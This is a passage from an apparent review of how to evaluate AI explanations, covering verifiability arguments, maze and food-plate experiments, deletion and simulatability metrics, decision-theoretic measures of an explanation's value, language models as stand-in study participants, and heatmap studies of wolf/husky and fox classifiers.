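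These participants agreed with the prediction 70.64 per cent of the time, compared with 54.32 per cent for the 136 who saw the real names. Of the 136, 70 held the two intuitions the researchers had expected, that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. The table shows how often those 70 agreed with each kind of prediction. Half the profiles were of people in their mid-twenties with a master's degree, as in the table. The other half were of people in their late forties with only a middle-school education, and for them the predictions were reversed.

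| Prediction for a young person with a master's degree | Highlighted attribute | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Above $50,000 | Education | 90.71% |
| Above $50,000 | Age | 83.57% |
| Below $50,000 | Age | 25.00% |
| Below $50,000 | Education | 22.14% |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the explanation, because they have the same prediction and differ in the highlighted attribute. The effect is about 7 percentage points. As Chen and colleagues point out, the much larger drop in the other rows could have occurred without any explanation, because the prediction already contradicts what these participants would have guessed.

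The comparison with the anonymous features also depends on the experiment's design. Half of the predictions went against common intuition, which lowered agreement among people who could recognise this. When the predictions matched their intuition, the 70 participants agreed more often than people who saw anonymous features did. So intuition made people more selective, not just more sceptical. The study can't show whether it made them more accurate, because it measured only agreement, and the people in the profiles were invented and had no true incomes. Chen and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't directly test the theorems.

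### Explanations that let people check the answer

If people need task knowledge to benefit from an explanation, explanations that require very little of it would help. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that when an AI system advises a person on a single decision, an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld don't extend this claim to debugging or auditing, where they think an account of the model's reasoning may well be useful.

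In the paper's main example, a person has to decide whether there is a way through a maze, and an AI system answers "yes". Without an explanation, the person must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the system also draws a route, they can follow it to check whether it crosses a wall. They accept the answer if the route crosses no walls, and otherwise solve the maze themselves.

This can pay off even with a poor AI system. Suppose that the system is right with probability a, that the person working alone is right with probability h, and that the person can always tell when the system is right. If the cases that the system gets wrong are no harder for the person than the others, the two together are right with probability

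a + (1 − a)h.

In an example from Fok and Weld, the person is right 80 per cent of the time and the system only 10 per cent, and together they are right 82 per cent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). If the system were also right 80 per cent of the time, the pair would be right 96 per cent of the time.

Fok and Weld compare the route through a maze to what computer scientists call a certificate. An example of a certificate is a colouring of the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Finding such a colouring may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking a proposed one means looking at each link once. The analogy applies to the effort a person makes, since a computer can solve a maze quickly.

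Even in a maze, a valid route proves that there is a way through, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none. And if the question changes slightly, to which of three exits is closest, a route to one of them doesn't help much. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest route to each exit would help. That seems right only if the person trusts that each route is the shortest, because they can check that a route is open and count its steps but can't easily rule out a shorter one.

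They treat verification as a matter of degree and expect that a route drawn for 90 per cent of the way would still save a person enough effort to be useful. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, with 264 people who looked for the shortest path in a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance, or accepting the AI system's advice when it is wrong. But the researchers left out part of the explanation to make people think for themselves, so the result may have little to do with easier checking.

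Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let a reader verify the answer. Suppose a system is asked where Einstein was born, answers "Ulm", and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If a system labels a film review "positive" and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader can't confirm the label from the highlight, because the rest of the review may call the film terrible. Fok and Weld call this second case "plausible but wrong". The opposite problem is a right answer given for the wrong reason, such as labeling a photo of a wolf "wolf" because there is snow in it. A person who notices the bad reason may reject the correct answer, and even if they don't, they still have to work out the answer from scratch.

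For some tasks, no explanation would let a person verify the model's answer. Whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, so no highlighted feature of the case could confirm the prediction.

Fok and Weld support their thesis with a table of 29 experiments from 25 papers. In 21, the explanations didn't allow verification and there was no complementary performance, which means people and an AI system together doing better than either alone. In five, where the tasks were solving mazes and answering questions, the explanations allowed verification and there was complementary performance. In the remaining three, people achieved complementary performance although the explanations didn't allow verification, but they also achieved it when they saw only the system's answer and confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

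The evidence for this striking pattern is weaker than the tidy split suggests. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the table includes no separate measure of how well participants could check the answers. The classification isn't always obvious. They count written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long documents as non-verifying in one experiment, but interactive rationales for similar questions as verifying in another. The five successes also come from tasks with definite answers that a person can look up or work out, while many of the failures come from forecasts. People may find it easier to work with an AI system on tasks with definite answers for other reasons too. An experiment that varies the ease of checking within one task would be better evidence.

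### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five such studies with 731 people. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so it isn't surprising that people often skipped it.

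Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people scored alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The first study, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. In small mazes (10 by 10 squares), the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance, as the researchers had predicted. They had expected a reduction in medium mazes (25 by 25) but didn't find one. In large mazes (50 by 50), which were hard to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those shown only the suggestion.

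The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". Overreliance was higher with the written path than with the highlighted one in both medium and large mazes, and the written path was no better than no explanation. Both versions describe the same route, so the difference must come from how much effort each takes to follow.

In a third, exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this condition accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was very small, and they had less to check themselves, because whoever draws the blue line must already know where the path breaks the rules. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this explanation includes information about z.

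The fourth study supported the other half of the idea, because people relied less on wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the fifth, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to follow.

These experiments show fairly convincingly that making an AI system's answers easier to check reduces overreliance in mazes. They are less clear about complementary performance, where people using the system do better than both the system alone and people working without it. In an exploratory analysis, people were more accurate in large mazes when they saw the highlighted path than when they saw only the suggestion. That comparison doesn't by itself establish complementary performance, although Fok and Weld list the study as a case of it.

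### Is a verifying explanation about the model?

The researchers drew the highlighted paths themselves without using a model, so the paths don't describe how any model worked. Vasconcelos and colleagues defend calling a path an explanation because the conclusion, which exit to take, follows logically from its steps. This is close to Hempel and Oppenheim's view of explanation. But the steps imply only that the exit can be reached, not that the AI system chose it, so the path explains a fact about the maze rather than about the system.

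An account of how a model decided can also show why its answer is right, as when a program finds an exit by tracing a route and then displays that route. In the wolf classifier, snow explains how the model chose its label but is a poor reason for that label. A verifying explanation is thus closer to what Freiesleben and König call a justification, with the extra requirement that the person can check it. For a single decision, Fok and Weld accept an unfaithful explanation if it lets the person verify the answer, just as people often find a solution by intuition and work out a proper argument for it afterwards.

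*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes "verifiability without transparency", in which a person questions a large language model about a claim and decides whether to accept it without ever learning how the model produced it. For example, suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random, such as that a speaker isn't in two rooms at once, and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, each random check has at least a 1 in J chance of finding it, whatever the model says in its defence.

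The drawback of this scheme is that people make mistakes, and a single failed check leads to rejection. Each extra check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected. If the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability 0.98 and the model always answers adequately, the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule after 20 checks is only 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. Zhang and colleagues proved their guarantees mathematically and ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, but no people took part, so it is still unclear how reliably people would carry out such checks.

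### Can an explanation help without revealing the answer?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, object that the verifiability thesis is too narrow. They treat an explanation as information and value it by how much it improves a decision. Within this framework, they argue, Fok and Weld count an explanation as useful only if it directly reveals the right answer, and so overlook how explanations, predictions and the features of a case are related. An explanation may reveal little about the answer and still help people make better use of what they can see for themselves. Even a statement of the model's overall accuracy, which is the same for every case, could do this by warning people that the model is unreliable.

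Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of people who might benefit from an explanation. The first sees the evidence unclearly. A heatmap that highlights a husky's muzzle might lead the shepherd to look there and recognise a dog, although the highlighting proves nothing. The second has accurate beliefs but doesn't always act on them well. This person can compare the highlighted features with those they would have relied on to estimate how likely the prediction is to be right, and weigh it accordingly.

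This second case is hard to distinguish from partial verification. If verification includes anything that helps a person judge more accurately whether the answer is correct, then comparing features counts. Fok and Weld can then accept the example, but their thesis excludes much less than it seemed to. The thesis is bolder if verification means being able to confirm the answer, as in the maze, but then the shepherd who looks at the muzzle is a counterexample, because the heatmap improved the shepherd's own judgement without proving the label correct.

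The stricter version may still be a good rule of thumb. Fok and Weld acknowledge that explanations were supposed to prompt people to notice a model's mistakes, but reply that on most tasks this hasn't produced complementary performance. Guo and colleagues show that a non-verifying explanation can help, though it may seldom do so.

A person needs task knowledge to assess an explanation. Fok and Weld note that a person can check a route only if they know what counts as a valid one, so the alien who gained nothing from "basketball" would gain nothing from the path either if it didn't know that walls are impassable. Guo and colleagues also conclude that a person with no information about how the features or the model's predictions relate to the truth can't assess the explanation, unless it directly includes something like the probability that the prediction is correct.

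At the opposite extreme, Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the model's features and its prediction doesn't help an ideal reasoner who sees all those features and knows how they relate to the truth. The explanation contains no information that the reasoner lacks. Explanations of this kind can therefore help only people who know something about the task but can't make full use of the information they have, such as the shepherd, who would recognize a husky by its muzzle but hadn't looked at it.

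## How can the usefulness of an explanation be measured?

An experiment could test whether a heatmap would get the shepherd to look at the husky's muzzle. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and sorted the possible tests into three levels.

In application-grounded tests, the most realistic kind, the people who will use the system do their actual job with it. For example, doctors diagnose patients with and without explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim say researchers should also check how much an explanation from another person would have helped. Human-grounded tests are cheaper because they use ordinary people and a simplified task, such as picking the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output. Functionally-grounded tests involve no people.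 They use a formula as a proxy for the explanation's quality, such as one that gives a better score to models that use fewer features.

The simpler tests are informative only if their results match those of the more demanding ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend formulas mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated, though they also allow them for immature methods and where an experiment would be unethical. They imagine a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, which researchers could use to work out which tasks resemble each other. Each cell would need an experiment on a real application, so they propose starting with guesses about which features make tasks alike, such as how much time the user has.

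### A test without people

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the two most popular formulas for scoring heatmaps, deletion and insertion. Deletion is based on the idea that removing the cause of a decision should change the decision.

Suppose the wolf classifier gives the husky in the snow a 0.95 probability of being a wolf. A program sorts the photo's pixels from the highest heatmap score to the lowest. It paints the top few grey, runs the classifier on the altered photo and records the new probability of "wolf". It repeats this with the next few pixels until the whole photo is grey. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) describes the usual step as 1 per cent of the pixels, or 502 in a photo 224 pixels square. The table uses larger steps and invented numbers to compare two heatmaps of the same photo.

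| Share of pixels painted grey | Probability of "wolf", snow highlighted | Probability of "wolf", muzzle highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 40% | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The score is the area under the curve that joins these points, and lower is better. It is 0.24 for the heatmap that highlights the snow and 0.63 for the one that highlights the muzzle, so the more faithful heatmap gets the better score. Insertion reverses the process. It starts from a blurred photo and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, and a faster rise in the curve gives a better score.

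Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately left people out of their deletion test. Earlier tests compared heatmaps with boxes that people had drawn around the object in the photo. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, such a test penalises a heatmap for correctly highlighting the road. This is a good reason to keep human opinion out of a test of faithfulness, but it means that deletion doesn't measure what people understand from the heatmap. The snow heatmap scores 0.24 whether its viewer concludes that the model relies on snow, suspects that it relies on the pale light, or can't read heatmaps at all.

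Deletion isn't a very dependable measure of faithfulness either, because the score depends on what replaces the missing pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 heatmap methods on over 2,000 images, replacing pixels with zeros, average values, noise and several other things. The ranking of the methods changed depending on which replacement was used.

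Even when a model's output is just a weighted sum of its pixels, which explanation method gets the best deletion score provably depends on whether the test sets pixels to zero or adds noise to them. Suppose one pixel has weight 2 and brightness 0.1, and another has weight 1 and brightness 0.9. Setting them to zero changes the output by 0.2 and 0.9, so the second pixel seems to matter more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by 1.0 and 0.5 on average, so the first pixel seems to matter more. Methods that multiply weight by brightness therefore score best with zeros, while methods that report only the weight score best with noise.

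Picard and colleagues looked for a way to replace parts of an image that removes information without producing images unlike any the model has seen. They found that the usual replacements fail at one or the other. With most replacements, the model still confidently named a class when nothing of the original photo remained. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80 per cent of its score came from images unlike those the model had seen. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* adds that deletion can reward the shape of the removed region instead of its content.

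A deletion score also means little without a comparison. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports scores of 0.486 and 0.544 for Grad-CAM heatmaps of two networks. Deleting pixels in random order gave 0.498 and 0.508, so the heatmaps did no better than chance.

### Asking people to predict the model

In a forward simulation test, a person sees an input and predicts what the model will output, whether or not that output is right. In a counterfactual simulation test, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts the output for an edited version of the input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the two tests this way. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally described a harder counterfactual test, in which the person says what would have to change to get a different output.

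In one version of forward simulation, people predict a model's output after seeing an explanation of that same output. Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that many explanations then give away the answer. LIME's display, for example, includes the probability that the model assigned to its prediction, so anyone who reads "wolf, 0.95" can predict "wolf" without learning whether the model relied on snow in the photo.

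Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining some inputs and testing people on others. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations, and predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. Hase and Bansal measured the effect of the explanations as the change in accuracy. They also balanced the inputs the model got right and wrong, so that people couldn't succeed by giving the true label. They required a prediction for every input, because otherwise a method that covers only a few special cases would look too good. In their counterfactual test, participants saw an explanation for the original input and predicted the model's output for an edited version.

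In these stricter tests most explanations had no clear effect. The participants were 32 undergraduates, who gave over 2,100 responses about five explanation methods and two kinds of data, film reviews and records of people's incomes. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71 per cent. A method that shows the most similar known case raised counterfactual accuracy by 9.5 points, from about 63 per cent. No other improvement was statistically significant. These gains may be slightly too high, since everyone saw the explanations second, after more practice. Julien Colin and colleagues devised a Utility score for image classifiers that instead compares people who learned with explanations and people who learned without them.

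Explanations in words often state the answer outright. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that about 85 per cent of human explanations in one dataset and 97 per cent in another allowed an observer to guess the answer from the explanation alone. They don't consider this a fault in an explanation, but it does inflate the score. Their correction begins by measuring the gain on each item, which is whether the observer predicts correctly from the input and explanation minus whether they do so from the input alone. They then average the gain separately for explanations that leak the answer and those that don't, and take the midpoint:

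LAS = ½ (average gain when the answer leaks + average gain when it doesn't)

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak, with an average gain of 0.30, and the other 20 have an average gain of 0.05. The plain average is 0.25, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is 0.175. A drawback of this correction is that when nearly all the explanations leak, the few that don't still determine half of the score. An explanation can also score below zero. In one multiple-choice question about when people buy more products, a person answered "economic boom" but gave the explanation "being able to use", which was one of the other choices. The explanation led the observer away from the person's answer and scored −1.

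### Ratings and joint accuracy

Asking people to rate an explanation is much easier than testing whether it helps them. Hase and Bansal did both, and found no sign that people's ratings predicted how much an explanation helped them in the counterfactual test. A combination of several explanation methods got some of the best ratings but didn't clearly improve people's predictions of the model's behavior.

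Joint accuracy, the share of decisions people get right with the AI system's help, is closer to what most users care about. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared it with ratings and simulation. Participants saw 24 photos of plates of food, and a simulated AI system classified each plate by whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of its nutrients. The system was right 75 per cent of the time. One kind of explanation showed four plates that the system identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

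In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the system's decision from the explanation. They were right 64 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation, but 62 per cent of them said they would prefer the system that showed similar plates. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of those who saw explanations, 63 per cent preferred the system that listed ingredients, and 65 per cent trusted it more. Yet when the system was wrong, people gave the right answer only 48 per cent of the time with ingredients, compared with 63 per cent with similar plates.

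Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from differences in effort. People who have to predict what the system will do can't avoid studying the explanation, so they prefer the one that takes less thought, but people judging a plate of food can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, as in the simplified task, perhaps because talking made them pay attention to the explanations.

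People's preference and trust reversed between the tasks, but neither task showed a significant difference in overall accuracy between the explanations. The study is therefore stronger evidence against relying on ratings than against simulation. In its simplified task, people also saw the explanation for the decision they had to predict, a weakness that Hase and Bansal criticised. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

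The study also shows how misleading joint accuracy can be. People were right 46 per cent of the time on their own, 68 per cent with the system's recommendations and 74 per cent with recommendations and explanations, which was still below the 75 per cent the system achieved alone. The difference between the explanations also appeared only when the researchers looked separately at the cases where the system was wrong.

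### Understanding as a set of abilities

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, suggest why measures of understanding can disagree. They treat understanding an AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants, as a set of abilities, and a person may have some without the others.

| Ability | Example | How researchers have tested it |
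|---|---|---|
| Recognising | A manager sees that April's number is a rank | They usually take it for granted |
| Assessing | April judges whether her rejection was unfair | People choose among equally accurate classifiers |
| Predicting | A consultant expects the system to rank April highly | People predict outputs for new inputs |
| Intervening | April adds details that will raise her rank | People find which attribute to change to alter a label |
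| Explaining | Someone describes how a decision tree reached its output | People find out why a classifier fails |
| Designing | A developer specifies a fair system from scratch | Speith and colleagues know of no experiment |

The abilities lower in the table tend to be more demanding, but Speith and colleagues don't claim that each requires the ones above it. Someone who can explain how the ranking works may not know enough about hiring to assess whether a rank is appropriate. Buçinca and colleagues' simplified task tested predicting, while their real task mostly tested assessing, so the two tasks measured different abilities.

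On this view, a researcher should first identify which ability a person needs. April needs to assess one decision. An auditor who has to certify that the system is fair must also predict that it will stay fair, and a developer who has to correct an unfair system must be able to intervene. But the list doesn't show how much an improvement in any of these abilities would be worth. A study that finds no improvement may also have used a task in which there was little to gain.

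### What an explanation could be worth

Guo and colleagues measure an explanation's value by how much it improves a decision. They begin with a decision task, which has four parts: the possible actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state before any evidence comes in, and a utility function that scores every action in every state.

In the main example, a doctor decides whether a patient should have a biopsy, which is an invasive test. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping the biopsy scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1 either way, because nobody finds out whether the patient has the disease. In the invented figures used here, that fixed amount is 0.5, and 40 of every 100 patients have the disease.

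A doctor who knows only these figures would score 0.4 on average by biopsying everyone and 0.5 by biopsying no one. The best score possible without evidence about the individual patient, here 0.5, is the *rational baseline*.

Now suppose that the scan and the model's prediction together produce a flag for 32 of the 40 sick patients (80 per cent) and 12 of the 60 healthy ones (20 per cent). Of the 44 flagged patients, 73 per cent are sick, so a biopsy is worth 0.73 points on average, compared with 0.5 for doing nothing. Of the 56 patients without the flag, only 8 (14 per cent) are sick, so doing nothing is better. The flagged patients contribute 32 points and the others 56 × 0.5 = 28, for a total of 60 points, or 0.60 per patient. Perfect information would raise this average to 0.70, with 40 points from the sick patients and 30 from the healthy ones.

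The 0.60 is the *rational benchmark*, the best average score that anyone could reach with this evidence. For a set of signals V, Guo and colleagues write it as

R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | V ] ]

The inner part is the expected utility of an action a, given the signals, when the state s is uncertain. The reasoner picks the action with the highest expected utility, and the outer E averages that utility over all possible signals.

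Three values follow from this. The *theoretic value* of explanation is the benchmark minus the baseline, here 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. It is the same for every explanation method because it measures how much could be gained by telling patients apart. If it is close to zero, there is little reason to expect any explanation to help.

The *human-complementary value* is the part of that gain people don't already achieve. Suppose that doctors who see the scan and the prediction notice what matters in only half of the flagged patients. They do biopsies on 16 sick and 6 healthy patients and leave the other 78 alone, which gives 16 + 39 = 55 points, or 0.55 per patient. That leaves 0.05 for an explanation to add. Guo and colleagues actually subtract the score that an ideal reasoner could reach knowing only the doctors' decisions, but in this example that score is also 0.55, because the ideal reasoner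 would copy those decisions.

The *behavioural value* is the change that an explanation causes when researchers give it to some people and not to others. If doctors with a heatmap notice three-quarters of the flagged patients instead of half, they biopsy 24 sick and 9 healthy patients. They score 24 + 33.5 = 57.5 points, so the heatmap adds 0.025 points per patient. That is half of the most an explanation could have added.

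The behavioural value can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretic value if people without an explanation do worse than the baseline. A doctor who did a biopsy on every patient would score 0.40, and could gain 0.10 just from learning how rare the disease is. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign that the task is badly designed.

The measured usefulness depends heavily on the utility function. The one in this example gives the same score to leaving a sick patient untreated as to leaving a healthy patient untreated, and many doctors would object to that. When the right function is unclear, Guo and colleagues propose calculating the theoretic value for a family of functions and reporting the lowest result.

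Estimating the benchmark from real data is also difficult. Every chest X-ray is unique, so a reasoner who had memorised which X-ray belonged to which patient would seem to make perfect decisions. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases and check the results on cases they had set aside. Using a collection of hospital records, and again taking 0.5 as the score for no biopsy, they estimate a theoretic value of about 0.12. Each explanation alone carried far less information than the full record, and examples of similar patients carried more than the feature scores from LIME or a related method, SHAP. The researchers inferred the "human" decisions in this demonstration by applying rules to radiology reports, rather than having doctors make decisions for it.

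A doctor may also know things that aren't in the record, such as how the patient looked, in which case a benchmark based on the record alone is too low. Guo and colleagues suggest adding the doctor's unaided decision to the evidence, since it reflects whatever the doctor noticed.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

The benchmark in the biopsy example doesn't include a heatmap, and adding one wouldn't change it. A fixed procedure produces the heatmap from the scan and the model's prediction, so an ideal reasoner who has both can work it out. They can therefore follow any rule that uses the heatmap, such as "do a biopsy if the lower left is red", without anyone showing it to them. This means that showing them the heatmap can't raise their best score. It can't lower it either, because they can ignore the heatmap.

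Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision. By the same argument, the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has everything that went into the model.

The proof assumes that the explanation depends on nothing about the patient except the input and the prediction. If the procedure also used an earlier scan that the reasoner hadn't seen, the heatmap could contain new information. LIME picks its samples at random, but this doesn't violate the assumption, because random draws unrelated to the patient can't reveal anything about their health. The proof also assumes that the reasoner sees the whole input, knows how often each combination of evidence goes with the disease, and calculates without effort or error.

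Real doctors don't meet the last two conditions. The doctors in the example had the same scans as the ideal reasoner but overlooked half of the patients who needed a biopsy. An explanation can help them if it is easier to learn how the highlighted areas relate to the disease than how the entire scan does. Guo and colleagues think people who present explanations tacitly assume this. The behavioural value measures whether it is true of a particular explanation and a particular group of people, so finding out normally takes an experiment with people. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies of people's decisions, but in a third demonstration, an audit, they had a language model make the decisions.

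### Stand-ins for human participants

Replacing participants with software would make experiments much cheaper. An early attempt, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), trained a machine-learning program to do Hase and Bansal's forward simulation task. With 16 training examples, the program was right 94.2 per cent of the time with LIME, 89.2 per cent with a method called Anchors and 82.3 per cent with no explanation. People had scored 81.9, 75.8 and 70.7 per cent. The order is the same, but the program scored much higher than people in all three conditions. The order of the human scores is also uncertain, because their margins of error are 7 to 9 points.

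In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tried to reproduce people's reasoning as well as their accuracy. They asked 20 students to talk through their reasoning while predicting an AI system's label from five attributes, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content. Some students saw how important each attribute was. Others saw signed scores, which also showed which label each attribute favoured. The researchers identified four strategies and wrote a program for each. They based the programs on a psychological theory that people compare a new case with similar ones they remember and gradually forget old ones.

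The students' strategies help show why explanations fail. All those who saw signed scores roughly added them up. Of those who saw only importance scores, some mistakenly looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the attributes themselves, and others gave up on the explanation. But adding up signed scores comes close to reading off the answer, which is the leak that Hase and Bansal warned about. Bin Rawshan and colleagues therefore also tested people without showing them explanations, and those who had trained with explanations still did better than those who had never seen any.

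Across the groups in the experiment, the accuracy of the programs simulating participants correlated at 0.988 with that of 335 real participants. The researchers had first fitted the programs to those same people and copied how common each strategy was among them, which makes the correlation less impressive than it sounds. The programs matched individual decisions better than standard machine-learning models did, but for signed scores, a small neural network did better on a measure that penalises extra parameters. Random guessing best described the behaviour of about 14 per cent of participants. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using the method to form hypotheses, which experiments with people would then have to test.

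Using language models as study participants requires no fitting. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) had 14 language models take part in adapted versions of five human studies. The people in those studies had improved a classifier, learned to predict blood alcohol levels, decided when to rely on an AI system, rated advice for getting a loan, and rated film recommendations. The paper compares only how people and models ranked the explanations or, in the loan study, whether they were less willing to act on advice that demanded more of them. The correlation between people and models, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.51 for loan advice to 0.76 for films. The best model overall, GPT-5 mini, reached 0.88, and the worst, Gemma 3 27B, reached 0.31.

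Kenny and colleagues compare the language models to two badly calibrated thermometers. The thermometers can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors differ by less than the rooms' temperatures do. In the blood alcohol study, people scored 63.6 per cent after counterfactual explanations and 61.4 per cent after causal ones. A language model is sure to rank the two kinds of explanation correctly only if its errors for them differ by less than this gap of 2.2 percentage points.

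Three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, so a model could easily agree with people by chance. Three of the six possible orders correlate with the human one at 0.5 or more. The calculations also treat the human rankings as certain, although some of the differences between conditions are small. The average is least certain for the study on improving a classifier, where most models scored 0.5 or more but Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet both scored −0.50. Kenny and colleagues advise using language models to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

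They also tried classifying short biographies, but left this task out of the main results because the language models were so accurate without help that an explanation could add little. A stand-in that reads the text this easily resembles the ideal reasoner, so testing it can't show whether an explanation would help a person who finds the text hard.

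## Do heatmaps help people understand image classifiers?

For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built a real classifier much like the invented one that relies on snow. They trained it on 20 photos they had picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

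The researchers wanted to know whether people would notice that the classifier relied on snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten photos with the classifier's labels. The classifier got eight right, but it labeled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered the same questions after seeing the photos with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that mattered most for each label.

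| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped, but we can't tell from the study how much. No group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from looking again, or from taking the repeated question as a hint. Almost half of the students suspected the snow from the start. Snow is also an unusually easy cue, since anyone can recognize a highlighted patch of it.

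### Predicting the classifier's labels

A much larger experiment dealt with the missing comparison group. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues used forward simulation rather than asking people whether they trusted a classifier. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed a practice session, a quiz about the instructions and attention checks.

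In each of three rounds, participants studied five photos with the classifier's labels and then predicted its labels for seven new photos. Six groups saw heatmaps on the study photos, each group from a different method. A seventh group saw only the photos and labels. An eighth saw maps of whatever stands out to the eye in each photo, computed without using the classifier. This group was included in case any coloured map, however uninformative, makes people pay closer attention.

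Participants saw no heatmaps during the tests, so they could not read the answer off one, a leak that Hase and Bansal had warned about. They could look back at the five photos they had just studied, so the test depended less on memory. With the animal photos, the researchers also made sure the classifier was wrong half the time, so someone who ignored the classifier and named the animal would score 50 per cent.

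The Utility score measures how much the heatmaps helped. If g(x) is the classifier's label for a new photo x, then after K study photos

Utility-K = P(a person who studied with heatmaps predicts g(x)) / P(a person who studied without them predicts g(x)).

A value of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference. The overall Utility is the area under the curve of these values over the three rounds, which is about the same as their average. The table shows this calculation for Grad-CAM on photos of wolves and huskies.

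| Photos studied | Correct with Grad-CAM | Correct without heatmaps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.6% | 55.7% | 1.39 |
| 10 | 85.7% | 66.2% | 1.29 |
| 15 | 84.1% | 62.9% | 1.34 |

The average Utility is 1.34, so people with Grad-CAM made about a third more correct predictions than people without it. Because Utility is a ratio, its maximum is lower on easier tasks. If people already predict 75 per cent of the labels correctly without help, even perfect predictions give a Utility of only 1.33.

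### Snow, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran the experiment with three classifiers. One told wolves from huskies by the background, as in the 2016 study. Another sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, so participants had to notice details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf. The third, a general-purpose network called ResNet-50, classified photos of red foxes and kit foxes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The researchers chose these two species because the network often confuses them. In the table, † marks a group that did significantly better than the group without heatmaps.

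| Map on the study photos | Wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34† | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22† | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20† | 1.13† | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11† | 0.98 |
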